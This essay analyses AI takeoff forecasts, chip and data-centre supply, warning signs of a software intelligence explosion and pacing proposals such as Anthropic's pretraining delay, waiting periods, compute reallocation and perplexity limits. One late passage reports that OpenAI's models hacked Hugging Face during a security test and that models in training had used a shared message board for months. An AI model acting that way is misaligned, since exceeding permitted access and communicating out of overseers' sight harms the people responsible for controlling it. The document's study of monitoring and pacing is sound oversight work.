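The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects a takeoff much shorter than three years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. By their definition, a company would then rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

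| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate for Anthropic | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's help per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in staff reports of AI's help | Mid-2028 |

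The dates agree fairly well, but the methods share much of their evidence. METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single influence. Before it appeared, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. A year earlier, the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had moved in the opposite direction, putting full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model. Forecasts that shift this much within a year are better evidence that a short takeoff is possible than of when it would happen.

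Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's model now simulates the training needed before software improvements take effect. Including this delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

TSMC's next Tainan fab, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028, shows what such forecasts mean for chip supply. If it starts its first production wafers in April 2028 and processing takes three months, the wafers would be finished in July. The chips would go on sale about ten weeks later and be running in a data centre around the end of 2028. The fab would reach full output one to two years after production began, between spring 2029 and spring 2030.

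| Forecast | Takeoff | Share of a three-year lead time | What the Tainan fab adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, if AI beats top experts by the end of 2027 | About a year | A third | Nothing |
| *AI 2027* at 65% of its original pace | Late 2027 to mid-2029 | About half | A few chips in the last six months |
| Superintelligence only by 2030 | Up to 3 years | Up to one | Close to full output by the end |

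The 65% estimate comes from Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who compared the scenario with actual progress in 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. By August the group thought progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. The 2030 date is an outer limit from the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who thinks superintelligence could plausibly come as early as 2027 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). None of these takeoffs lasts long enough for fabs ordered in response to cause repeated steps.

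Critics question how soon this will happen more than whether it will. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the forecasters overestimate how much AI speeds up research. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its best AI models. OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to use its newest AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30%, which by Tadepalli's calculation implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. That estimate leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

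Tadepalli's other objection matters more for fabs. METR's report on how far AI can automate AI research contains no evidence that superhuman AI researchers would soon surpass experts in every other field. Surpassing those experts might require data from laboratories, factories and offices, which AI companies can't get by doing more research. If AI took over AI research in 2027 but needed until 2032 to master other fields, the takeoff would last well over one fab lead time, so fabs ordered in 2027 would open in time to affect it.

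## Estimating how much warning each kind of burst gives

Warning time starts as the lead time left when a sign of a coming burst becomes visible. People then use up part of it noticing the sign and working out what it means:

Warning time = time from sign to burst − time to notice − time to interpret.

TSMC announced its next 3-nanometre fab in Tainan in mid-October 2026, and the fab's first chips should be running in data centres about 26 months later, around the end of 2028. TSMC has not disclosed the fab's capacity. If analysts need three months to estimate it, about 23 months of warning remain. A software burst might show its first signs only six months ahead, so three months of analysis would use up half the warning.

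### Signs of new chips

The times in the table run until the extra chips are working in a data centre. For fabs, this is about eight months after volume production starts, as calculated earlier for the Tainan fab.

| Sign | Who can see it | Time until the chips run | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land contract for a fab | City officials, local press | 3–4 years | The chipmaker may wait for demand before building |
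| Orders for chipmaking machines | Toolmakers; investors see totals | 2½–3½ years | The machines may make phone chips |
| Fab announcement | Everyone | 2–2½ years for the latest Tainan fab | Companies announce fabs at different stages |
| Turbine deposits and power deals | Suppliers, utilities, some investors | 2–3 years | The buyer may cancel or resell |
| Long-term memory contracts | Both parties; investors see totals | 1–5 years | Customers may overestimate their needs |
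| Data-centre construction | Anyone with satellite images | 1–3½ years | Sites open late or in phases |
| AI chip sales | Investors, every quarter | About 3 months | Some chips wait in storage |

A rise in chip supply large enough to count as a step would be very hard to hide. After a year of flat output, chipmakers would have to produce about 14 times as much computing power the next year, as calculated earlier. Logic, memory, packaging and power would all have to expand together, so several of these signs would appear at once.

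Smaller surges can come with much less warning because they need no new buildings. Nvidia's sales of AI computing power more than doubled in one quarter of 2023 without new fabs. When a chipmaker switches an existing line to AI chips, the first chips can be running about eight months later. Outsiders can't see what a line is making, so they may learn of the switch only from sales figures, three months before those chips are running. A single lab can grow even faster by renting chips that are already running, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

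Data centres are the easiest part of the supply chain to watch from outside. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes a public database of large sites that Epoch AI opened in November 2025. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news, social media and satellite images, so it may find a site late if nobody has mentioned it publicly. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images but sells its results to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

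Forecasts based on these signs can change substantially within months. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest site of 2026 would reach the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, in projections reposted in *AI data centers will need huge amounts of power* (2025). By June 2026, the projected record for the year had fallen by about a fifth, to 1.1 million. The earlier projections also had two sites reaching 5 million each in late 2027 or early 2028, while the later ones put the record at 3.7 million in January 2028. Delays to a site give people extra time, but repeated delays may lead them to ignore the next forecast.

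Overestimating build times is worse than underestimating them. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), based on weekly satellite monitoring of 138 American projects, reports that build times have shortened by five months. Someone who still expects a site to take 24 months would get a fifth less warning than they expected. SynMax's figure covers only projects that break ground, so it doesn't show how many announced sites will be built.

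Even a perfect count of chips wouldn't show how they are being used. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the sites it tracks for experiments, training or serving customers. If a lab moved half its chips from serving customers to research, satellite images wouldn't show the change.

### Signs of a software burst

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software progress could keep accelerating even if the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Such a burst would not show up in construction records, and most of the useful evidence would be inside the labs. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) note that the public gets most of its information about AI and its risks from AI companies.

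*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that looked for better signs. Participants ranked research tasks in four levels, from engineering through experiments and new ideas to setting a lab's strategy. Benchmarks exist for the two lower levels, but the participants knew of none for the upper two. AI has to master the upper levels before it can take over research completely, so the clearest evidence may appear only shortly before it does. Hiring and spending figures are easier to interpret but come later, because a lab's staff could lose most of their role before the lab changes whom it employs.

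Public benchmarks also stop being useful as models improve. According to Anthropic, AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of the published research results in one benchmark to mastering it within fifteen months. METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 show how long interpretation can take. In August the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, it was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

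In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review came 16 weeks after 15 July and still did not settle whether they had crossed it.

The table shows how much warning time such a delay would use up if the first clear sign appeared 26 or 13 weeks before a burst. The 16 weeks come from this case, and the shorter times are guesses.

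| Who is watching | Time to interpret | Warning if the sign comes 26 weeks ahead | Warning if it comes 13 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | 2 weeks | 24 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Outside evaluators working inside the lab | 6 weeks | 20 weeks | 7 weeks |
| The public, after an outside review | 16 weeks | 10 weeks | None (3 weeks late) |

A delay of any given length misses more progress during a burst than at the usual pace. Forethought estimates in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that a software burst has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period. At three times the usual pace, 16 weeks would bring about 11 months of ordinary progress, and at ten times the pace, about three years.

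Some internal measures could give earlier notice if labs published them promptly. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster after February 2026, but the company didn't release the data until November. Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's curve. Researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which makes it a fairly early sign. But it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a burst that came from those gains could leave the loss on its old trend.

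Staff surveys are quick but unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

A burst's effects may come with more warning than the burst itself. Tadepalli thinks AI might take time to master fields outside AI research, and Toner and colleagues suggest that governments could use such a lag to respond. Workshop participants disagreed about whether the lag would occur.

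### Anthropic's measures of AI-led research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs publish three measures: how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the lab divides its compute. Anthropic estimates that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that "leading" means making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in their ratings would affect the estimate.

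The share differs from how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI had probably sped up Anthropic's research by more than that, because it also helps with work that people lead. But by the same arithmetic, the last part of the rise would speed up research the most. The table also gives the dates at which AI would reach each share if the share keeps rising by about four percentage points a month, or if it follows an S-curve through the two known points. These dates are based on a February figure of exactly 1%.

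| Share of work that AI leads | Speed-up from that share alone | Date on a straight line | Date on an S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| 50% | 2 times | February 2027 | October 2026 |
| 90% | 10 times | Late 2027 | Early 2027 |

Two data points aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and the share might also level off. A third point in December 2026 would help a great deal, because the share would then be about 43% on the straight line and 79% on the S-curve. Monthly figures would therefore be far more useful as a warning than a report every six months.

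The compute measure would show whether a lab was moving chips from customers to experiments, which satellite images cannot. Anthropic calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, and plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the same kind of access as its internal risk teams. That could save much of the 16 weeks if the evaluators can publish what they find. But one lab's figures would reveal little about a burst at another, and Toner and colleagues found that the transparency laws passed by January 2026 did little to make labs disclose such information.

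### How a flat stretch can give false reassurance

People may take a flat stretch as proof that AI has stalled. Leicht (2024) argues in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that governments would then lose interest in regulation, while companies would press them to remove safeguards in order to restart growth. People who had warned of rapid progress would also lose credibility, even if they had been wrong only about the timing.

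There has been no long plateau since then to test this prediction about politics. But people can misjudge the pace even without one. In 2026, Todd observed in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that most people were debating whether AI had hit a plateau, while people in Silicon Valley were debating whether progress had become faster than exponential. Anthropic had just released two models less than three months apart and announced Mythos two months later.

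In the dated example above, a software burst in 2028 is followed by two years in which effective compute grows only threefold a year, compared with sevenfold in 2027. By the end of 2030, anyone who followed only AI performance would have two years of evidence that progress had slowed. The extra fabs, which anyone following construction would have known about since 2028, would open the next month. So when chip supply causes the slowdown, the best way to avoid false reassurance is to keep tracking fab construction.

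If a shortage of ideas causes a quiet period, tracking factory construction won't help predict when it will end. The quiet period should lower one's estimate of the chance of another burst, but not by much. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that a software burst will start within ten years and thinks it is equally likely to start in any of those years. After two years without one, the chance that it will start in the remaining eight is still 44%. A commenter on the forum post *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* similarly points out that if AI at one level of ability doesn't set off a burst, AI at the next level still might.

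The post suggests that if progress kept accelerating after chip supply had nearly reached its limit, this would be strong evidence that AI labour can sustain a burst without more compute.

### Ideas that wait for new chips

A flat stretch could also make the next burst larger. Researchers would keep having ideas, but they could not test the ones that need more computing power until new chips arrived. The size of this effect depends on how many ideas work only at a larger scale.

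Suppose researchers find enough improvements each year to double effective compute. Compute stays flat for two years and then quadruples in the third.

| Share of software gains that need new chips | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2-fold | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| Half | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold | 16-fold |
| All | 1-fold | 1-fold | 32-fold |

Effective compute ends up 32 times as high in every row. Ideas that have to wait for new chips affect only the timing of this growth, and they can't add more to the jump than researchers found during the flat stretch before it. In the last row, the stored ideas multiply effective compute by four. By the relationship that Whitfill and colleagues measured, that would multiply AI's time horizon by about 1.9, on top of the effect of the new chips.

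An idea that works on existing chips is not stored, because the lab can use it within weeks or months. Better training tasks for reinforcement learning may often be like this, since developers might be able to refine them with very little compute. The forum post lists other evidence that would support the same conclusion, such as academics with few chips making large contributions, or methods from small projects working as well in large ones.

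Ideas that do need scale may not have to wait for new fabs either. As calculated earlier, a quarter of the chips Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 could do a training run at least ten times as large as those behind most of its 2026 models. An idea would have to wait only if it needed far more than that, or if Anthropic refused to take the chips from customers and other experiments. The partial store in the middle row therefore seems more likely than the last row, and even half may be too high.

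The missing input can also be a particular kind of chip. A comment under *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* describes how a developer could pretrain a very large model on older hardware and keep it until new TPUs arrive with enough memory in one closely connected group to run reinforcement learning on it efficiently. The model would then improve soon after the chips were switched on. The commenter also thinks the largest training systems have been growing 12-fold every two years since 2022. That averages about 3.5-fold a year, but the new capacity could reach the labs in a few large jumps.

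A larger model can produce a jump in progress without lasting acceleration. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggested that Mythos Preview's gains might have come from a new, larger class of model, and that later models might return to a slower pace. METR's data on Anthropic's unreleased models have since made lasting acceleration more plausible.

Labs could test each promising technique at several sizes before new chips arrive to estimate how much more it would help with the added compute. If its advantage grows steadily as runs get larger, it will probably help more on a bigger cluster. If the advantage stays the same, the lab is already getting the full benefit.

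Leicht describes the reverse problem, in which there are enough chips but too few new ideas. If AI research stalled for two years while the world's stock of chips kept tripling every year, the next good idea would have nine times as much compute to run on. This kind of burst is harder to prepare for because the lab that had the idea might be the only one to know about it, whereas an increase in chip supply would be visible years ahead. Businesses would also have built AI into more of their services by then, so a better model would reach users sooner.

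### Warning under each pattern of growth

The simplest alarm goes off when effective compute reaches half of some dangerous level, so the warning time is the time it takes to double from there. The table compares this alarm with the signs described above, using the growth rates from the earlier examples and allowing time to interpret the signs.

| Pattern | Warning from an alarm at half the dangerous level | Warning from earlier signs |
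|---|---|---|
| Smooth growth, 2-fold a year | 12 months | Several years, from the trend itself |
| Waves, 1.6-fold to 2.5-fold a year | 9–18 months | 2–3 years for new capacity, much less for changes in demand |
| Steps caused by new chips, 8-fold in the fast year | 4 months | 2–3 years |
| Single software burst, 1,000-fold in a year | 5 weeks | From none to about 5 months |

If it takes 16 weeks to interpret the alarm, smooth growth still leaves about eight months of warning, and waves leave five to fourteen months. A step leaves almost no time, and in a software burst the alarm comes 11 weeks too late.

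People who track fabs and data centres can have years to prepare for a step caused by new chips. Waves are harder to time than steps because analysts can count the plants under construction but are poor at predicting demand, as was clear when memory prices more than doubled in 2026. A software burst gives useful warning only if someone inside the lab recognises it early and tells people outside.

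## Choosing when to intervene

A measure can affect a burst only if it takes effect beforehand. The intervention window is the period in which a given measure can still change what happens, and it ends earlier for slower measures:

Last useful start = date of the burst − time to agree on the measure − time for it to take effect.

Suppose a government expects a burst in January 2030 and needs a year to pass any law. By January 2027, it would have to introduce a bill to ban new data centres that take two years to build. It could wait until almost the end of 2028 to introduce a bill on how labs use their existing chips.

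### Measures in order of delay

| Limits on | Who could act | Time to take effect | What would change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs and EUV machines | Governments of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the US; ASML and chipmakers | About 1½–4 years | Future output of all advanced chips | Fewer phones, PCs and cars |
| Data centres and power | Local and national governments, utilities | 1–3 years | Where and when new chips run | Lost investment, idle chips |
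| Sales of AI chips | Governments, chip designers | 3–8 months | Growth of the installed stock | Lost sales |
| How labs use existing chips | Labs and their governments | Days or weeks | Pace of research and training | Labs may lose their lead |

The Dutch government is in a strong position to limit lithography because only ASML makes EUV machines. But even a complete halt to deliveries would take effect slowly. By the earlier figures, the world will have about 340 EUV machines at the end of 2026, and ASML plans to add some 85 in 2027. If it delivered none that year, chipmakers would end 2027 with a fifth fewer machines than planned. Upgrades to old machines would make up part of the difference, and AI companies would feel the shortage last, because they can outbid phone and PC makers.

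Limits on fabs are also slow to reverse. If a government cancelled a fab in 2027 and changed its mind in 2029, the fab's first chips might not be running until 2032 or later.

Limits on data centres take effect sooner, and they could still affect chips that Nvidia has already announced. Nvidia has announced its Rubin Ultra systems for 2027, but Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, expects companies to install most of them in 2028 and 2029. These limits fail if builders move to another state or country, convert an existing building as xAI did, or generate their own power. They also become expensive once the chips have arrived, because a gigawatt site holds $30–35 billion of chips that lose most of their value within three years. Keeping the site switched off costs its owner roughly $10 billion a year.

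Rules on how chips are used avoid these delays but are harder to check. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could follow AI progress fairly easily while it came mainly from larger pretraining runs, because those runs need scarce chips and energy that outsiders can track. Satellite images can't show what chips are doing, so a government that wants to act quickly needs access to the labs' own records.

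### What could still affect 2027

Suppose someone in December 2026 wants to slow AI research in 2027. A lab has 100 units of compute on 1 January, would add another 100 evenly over the year, and spends 66% of its compute on making AI more capable. The last column compares the total compute the lab would spend on this work in 2027 with what it would spend if nobody acted.

| Measure starting on 1 January 2027 | First effect on running compute | Capabilities compute used in 2027 |
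|---|---|---|
| Start no new fabs | Late 2029 or 2030 | 100% |
| Deliver no EUV machines | Autumn 2028 | 100% |
| Start no new data centres | 2028–2030, sooner in existing buildings | About 100% |
| Start no wafers for AI chips | September 2027 | 96% |
| Sell no AI chips | April 2027 | 81% |
| Switch on no new chips | At once | 67% |
| Cut the capabilities share from 66% to 20% | At once | 30% |

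It is already too late for the first three measures. Even blocking a fab that is about to open would barely help. The Tainan fab is due to start production in the first half of 2027, and its first chips would be running sometime between September 2027 and February 2028.

The table also overstates the effect of the measures on wafers and sales, because a leading lab could rent chips from other users, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. But the table assumes that the lab's compute only doubles. If the lab's compute would otherwise quadruple, switching on no new chips would reduce capabilities compute to 40% instead of 67%. Changing how the lab uses its chips would still reduce capabilities compute further.

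Time spent negotiating matters as much as the choice of measure. If the cut to 20% started in July instead of January, the lab would use 59% of the capabilities compute it would have used without the cut, almost twice as much as with a January start. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that passing a bill can take longer than a generation of models. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to slow down and would need little time to set up the rules. If both are right, an order under existing powers or a voluntary commitment has a much better chance of affecting 2027 than a new law.

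Leicht expects politicians to soon want a way to slow AI. If they have no well-designed measure ready, they may shut down a lab or ban new models. Preparing such a measure during 2027 could therefore be worthwhile even if it comes too late for that year.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two voluntary measures. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable AI.

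The forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the delay to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller figure. In it, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

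The effect is so small because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep looking for better algorithms, using the chips that the training run would have occupied. When the run starts in January, it will benefit from whatever they have found. Anthropic loses only six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would make research 6% faster than the current one does, getting it 42 days late would set research back by 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days.

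This calculation measures only how far the delay postpones later AI. It leaves out the benefit of having better security before the new model exists, which was one of Anthropic's main reasons for waiting. A commenter on the forum post points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and this could matter more than the delay. By Greenblatt's formula, losing a tenth of its research labour would slow a lab's software progress by about 6%, or three weeks over a year.

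The 14-day wait has a larger modelled effect because it applies to every new frontier model. The table shows how long different waits would delay three milestones if Anthropic or a government kept them in place throughout a takeoff. The last column comes from a separate run of the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Wait before using a new model for research | AI does all AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
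|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for a wait of 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months for a wait of 60–90 days | 126 days |

The delays grow towards the end of a takeoff because each model helps to build the next, and by then even a model two weeks old is well behind the newest one. But researchers can always use the previous model, which limits the loss. Gould and Bostock point out that none of these delays is nearly as long as the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

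In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, starting with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly short. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks, even if research stopped completely during each one.

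Investors did not treat Anthropic's commitments as expensive. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The shares had fallen below their initial offering price the week before, so some of the rise may have been a rebound.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a waiting period before internal deployment, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. The wait would begin when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor. Training could continue during the wait. If the rule blocked training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and they would accumulate better algorithms to use once the wait ended.

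### Moving compute away from capabilities research

A larger slowdown would require labs to do less research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each lab use a smaller share of its compute to make AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and the share serving customers rises from about 20% to 51%. The rest goes to safety research, monitoring and spare capacity.

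Their broad definition of capabilities work covers experiments on algorithms, preparing training data, training itself and any AI agents that help with these tasks. It also covers projects that improve both safety and capabilities. Customer use that feeds back into training counts too, and makes up 2 of the 66 percentage points.

The proposal has four steps:

1. The lab records every job it runs, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long.
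2. It converts the totals to a common unit, such as H100-hours, and uses AI and human reviewers to classify each job.
3. It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capabilities work.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

Dean and Larsen suggest that labs first include these reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires them to publish. Later, the figures should appear in financial disclosures or fall under a law with serious penalties, so that a lab has more to lose by misreporting them.

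Cutting the share from 66% to 20% leaves a lab with 30% of its former capabilities compute. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress would continue at 58% of its old speed if the amount of research labour stayed the same. But AI agents do part of that labour, and their compute would be cut too. If they did all of it, progress would fall to 30% of its old speed. The actual figure should be between 30% and 58%, and would fall as AI took over more of the research.

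The effect wears off unless the limit gets stricter. A lab whose total compute grows fourfold a year would be back at its old amount of capabilities compute after about ten months, even at 20% of the total. To hold the amount steady for two years, the lab would have to cut the share to about 5% by the end of the first year and just over 1% by the end of the second. A cap on the amount would avoid this problem, but it would leave the lab with more and more chips it could switch back to research.

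Reallocation is also one of the cheapest measures that could affect 2027, at least in the short run, because the lab would have about two and a half times as much compute to sell to customers while chips are scarce. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg has already suggested Meta might make such a shift. The greater drawback is that a lab could fall behind a competitor that doesn't reallocate, so labs have good reason to want a common rule.

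The weak point of such limits is how they define capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot draw a precise line between it and other research, and Leicht thinks the limits would be fairly easy to game. An imperfect limit could still have a large effect. If a lab used a tenth of its compute for capabilities work under the wrong label, the true share would be 30% instead of 20%, still less than half the original 66%.

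### Limits based on pretraining loss

Another approach is to limit how capable the models become. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing the limits on perplexity, whose logarithm is the pretraining loss described earlier, and on other measurements. Labs would agree on common limits and would not cross each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone.

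*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent OpenAI model. According to Pachocki, transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear once the loss fell below 0.8.

Loss has an advantage over compute as the basis for a limit, because it also reflects better algorithms. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, makes this point and notes that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A lab could train a far stronger model without exceeding a compute limit, but better pretraining would lower the model's loss.

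Kaplan welcomed the data but objected to using loss alone as a limit. Lorica (2026) describes two of the problems in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. First, labs would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment difficulties. The effect could be large, as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Second, labs could spend the time finding better training methods.

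Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, take the first problem further. They find it plausible that later training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build better AI despite the limit. They also show why labs would need auditors. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet could be very capable. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but they would find it harder to judge a lab that had changed its training objective for legitimate reasons.

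The second problem means progress could resume with a jump. At OpenAI's recent pace, improvements in algorithms and chips lower loss by about 0.156 a year. If they continued at that pace during a six-month limit, a lab could reduce its loss by about 0.08 soon after the limit ended, which is half the gap between GPT-4 and the model that scored 0.76. Larsen and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well, although they would support Pachocki's proposal even without that restriction.

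### Flat stretches as windows for action

If growth came in steps, the flat stretches between them might seem the natural time for safety work and agreements. Safety researchers could study one generation of models for longer before the next replaced it. Rivals might also find it easier to agree. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of AI companies, says that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. That pressure should be weaker when a chip shortage is slowing everyone.

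Attention could fade at the same time. But public concern depends on incidents as well as the pace of progress. Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became much more alarmed after OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. The investigation revealed that models in training had been using a shared message board for months. Such incidents could also happen in a flat stretch, since people would keep putting existing models to new uses. Negotiators would do well to have a draft agreement ready, because they can't choose when an incident will happen.

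Software research would continue as well. By the earlier estimates, a lab with no new chips could still increase its effective compute 3.5-fold a year if its research labour grew tenfold each year. An agreement that covered only new chips would not limit this growth.

Limiting new capacity would get harder as the flat stretch went on, because companies would want to use the memory and turbines they had already committed to pay for. In the dated example, where a flat stretch begins in January 2029, firms would already have spent a year building the extra fabs that end it, and they would resist a ban on using those fabs. They might accept a rule that reserved most of the new chips for customers, because they could still earn a return.

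### How a pause stores up progress

Chips keep arriving during a deliberate pause, unlike in a flat stretch caused by a chip shortage. Suppose a lab's compute grows fourfold a year, its software improves 3.5-fold a year, and it stops some of its activities for a year. The table shows how much unused progress it would have at the end, using the earlier estimate of how AI's time horizon depends on effective compute.

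| What stops for a year | What continues | Stored gain in effective compute | Stored gain in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training runs | Algorithm research and chip deliveries | 14-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Training and algorithm research | Chip deliveries | 4-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Training and chip deliveries | Algorithm research | 2.25-fold | 1.4-fold |
| All three | Nothing | None | None |

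The lab could use most of the stored gain once it finished a new training run, which might take three months. In the year after a pause that stopped only training, effective compute could grow about 200-fold, because the stored progress would multiply it by 14 and that year's own progress would multiply it by 14 again. A badly designed pause could therefore cause the kind of step that factory delays alone do not.

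This is a reason to end a pause gradually, but not necessarily to avoid one. Larsen and colleagues argue that stored progress makes a pause harmful only if the faster growth afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good. If a lab released its 14-fold gain over three years instead of all at once, growth in each of those years would be 2.4 times the usual rate. The limits might also last, and then nobody would use the stored gain.

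Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how long a slowdown should last. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and that the United States should pause now while it seeks an international agreement. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown of a few months might fit within that lead, but one of several years would need China's cooperation.

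The length of the slowdown also determines whether slow measures are worth taking. In July, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If the installed stock of chips grew by only 35% a year from 2027, it would be about 50 times as large by 2040, and any lab that broke the agreement could make very rapid progress. Limits on new fabs and lithography machines would prevent much of that growth. Limits that began in 2027 would not affect chip supply that year, but they would affect it for most of the decade before 2040.
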